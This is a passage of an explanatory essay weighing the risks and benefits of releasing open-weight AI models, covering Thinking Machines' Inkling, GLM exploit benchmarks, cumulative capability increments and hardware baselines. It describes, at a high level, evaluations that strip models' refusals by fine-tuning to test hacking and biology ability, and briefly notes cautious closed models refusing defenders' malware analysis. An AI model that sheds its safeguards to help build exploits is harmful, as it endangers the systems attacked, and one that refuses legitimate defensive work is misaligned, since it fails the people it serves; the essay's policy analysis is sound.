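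This test was milder than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines removed the models' refusals but does not describe training them to be better at biology or hacking. That may have made little difference, since Wallace and colleagues found that most of their gains in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and that training on hacking produced almost no gain. A more serious weakness is that the post compares Inkling with "existing open-weight models" without giving scores. Willison also says the model card is much shorter than he expects from American labs.

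Inkling itself did not go through the stages either. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the full weights were on Hugging Face when Thinking Machines announced the model. The company held back only Inkling-Small until it had finished testing, so it published the larger model first. The stages are a plan for stronger models. That plan depends on what evidence should allow a move to the next stage, what should stop one, and how to measure whether the world is ready, and the company concedes that it has not yet settled these questions. The middle stage is also part of the company's business, since it sells access to Tinker, a service for retraining models.

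Thinking Machines hopes that developers can eventually remove dangerous abilities and keep the useful ones. It cites research in which filtering dangerous documents out of the training data lowered scores on harmful tasks without affecting other abilities. But OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, and the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without that reduction. Halving is a weak form of filtering, and more thorough filtering might work for biology, where much of the danger lies in specific facts. Hacking looks harder to separate from useful abilities because it draws on the same skills as programming. Z.ai saw its model improve at hacking as it got better at long coding tasks.

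### The case for open weights

The strongest practical argument for open models is privacy. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its records to another company. Neither does a business that has just been hacked, whose logs may contain passwords and customer data. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach. A defender with the weights also doesn't need a supplier's permission to examine malicious code, which a cautious closed model may refuse to do because the task resembles an attack.

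Open weights also help researchers. Thinking Machines points out that we know how shallow refusal training is only because people outside the large labs could study the weights directly. Defenders can build on open models too. The winning team in a US government contest for automated cyber defence fine-tuned a model to find and repair flaws, and OpenAI turned gpt-oss into tools for classifying harmful content. The underlying political argument is that without strong open models, a few companies would decide how everyone's AI behaves.

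These benefits are real, but they don't all require publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. A hospital needs a competent model on its own hardware, but not one that can write exploits. Developers can give vetted researchers access to the weights under contract, and give defenders a monitored service, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. These arrangements exclude people the developer doesn't know or trust, and would probably affect researchers in poorer countries most. That is a serious drawback, and it has to be weighed against the fact that nobody can undo a release.

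The argument from defence also assumes that defenders can use the model as quickly as attackers can, which is least true of machines that nobody maintains. An attacker needs to find only one unfixed flaw. Z.ai chose a delay of two weeks, which is a short time to fix anything on a large network. For these reasons, sceptics of open release would let a developer publish a more capable model only after the developer has shown that the retrained version is safe enough.

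Marginal reasoning also weakens the case for release. If Inkling adds little risk because similar models are already available, it also adds little to privacy, research or defence. Its added benefits come from how it differs from those models, such as better handling of images and sound or having an American supplier, and these may still be worthwhile. But a developer shouldn't weigh the full benefits of open models in general against only the extra risk of its own model.

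### When every release adds a little

Suppose that each developer publishes a model only if it is no more than d points better at something dangerous than the best open-weight model so far. After n releases, the best open model can be better than the first by as much as:

n × d

Each developer has followed the rule, but nothing in the rule ever stops the process. Wallace and colleagues saw this problem in their own argument and warn that developers should also consider absolute risk. Otherwise, a series of releases could bring open models to High or Critical even though each step looks small.

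Measurement error makes it easier for small advances to add up unnoticed. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their tests had confidence intervals several percentage points wide. If a test can't reliably detect a four-point difference, a developer can honestly report that a model four points better shows no clear advance. Eight such gains would raise the best open model's ExploitBench score from GLM-5.2's 24.4% to above GLM-5.3's 54.4%.

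Open-weight models gained about 30 points on ExploitBench in two releases after GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, and found that its safeguards already allowed it to help develop exploits. CAISI reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 then scored 32%, a gain of about eight points. GLM-5.3 added another 22. Judged by marginal risk, this last step should have been the hardest to justify, and Z.ai did recognise it as unusual and waited two weeks. Gradual progress is therefore only part of the problem, since no law or agreement limited how large a step Z.ai could take.

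Open models are also getting closer to closed ones at hacking. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. An open model can also directly help developers train later ones. Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5, an earlier open model from Moonshot, in the last phase of Inkling's training. A developer that estimates its model's marginal risk only from what people could do with it at release will miss what other developers could later build from it.

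The marginal argument is still right that once GLM-5.3 is public, a company that withholds an equally capable model of the same size protects almost nobody and deprives its customers of a useful product. If only careful companies observed an absolute limit, its main effect would be to give their competitors the market. Such a limit therefore works best if all the leading developers of open models accept it, and at present they don't.

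A partial remedy would be for developers to compare each new model with the best open-weight model of a fixed date, say January 2026, and report both the total increase since then and their own contribution. The total would show the combined effect of successive models, even when the latest contribution was close to zero. Developers could also require the retrained model to stay below an absolute threshold, whatever else is available, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. By the end of 2026, it is doubtful that GLM-5.3 would pass such a test. It appears to automate much of the work of exploiting flaws, which is one of the two ways to reach High in OpenAI's cyber category, although Z.ai is not bound by OpenAI's framework.

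The baseline should also take account of hardware. Suppose a 27B model exactly matched GLM-5.3 at writing exploits. It would run on a single gaming card, so many more people could use it with no cloud company in a position to notice, yet a comparison of the two models' scores would show no marginal risk. The sensible comparison is with the best model that already runs on the same hardware, and by that standard the release would be a very large step. If the lag of 11 to 22 months suggested for single-card models on private tests holds, a single-card model could match the April 2026 abilities of Mythos Preview between March 2027 and February 2028.
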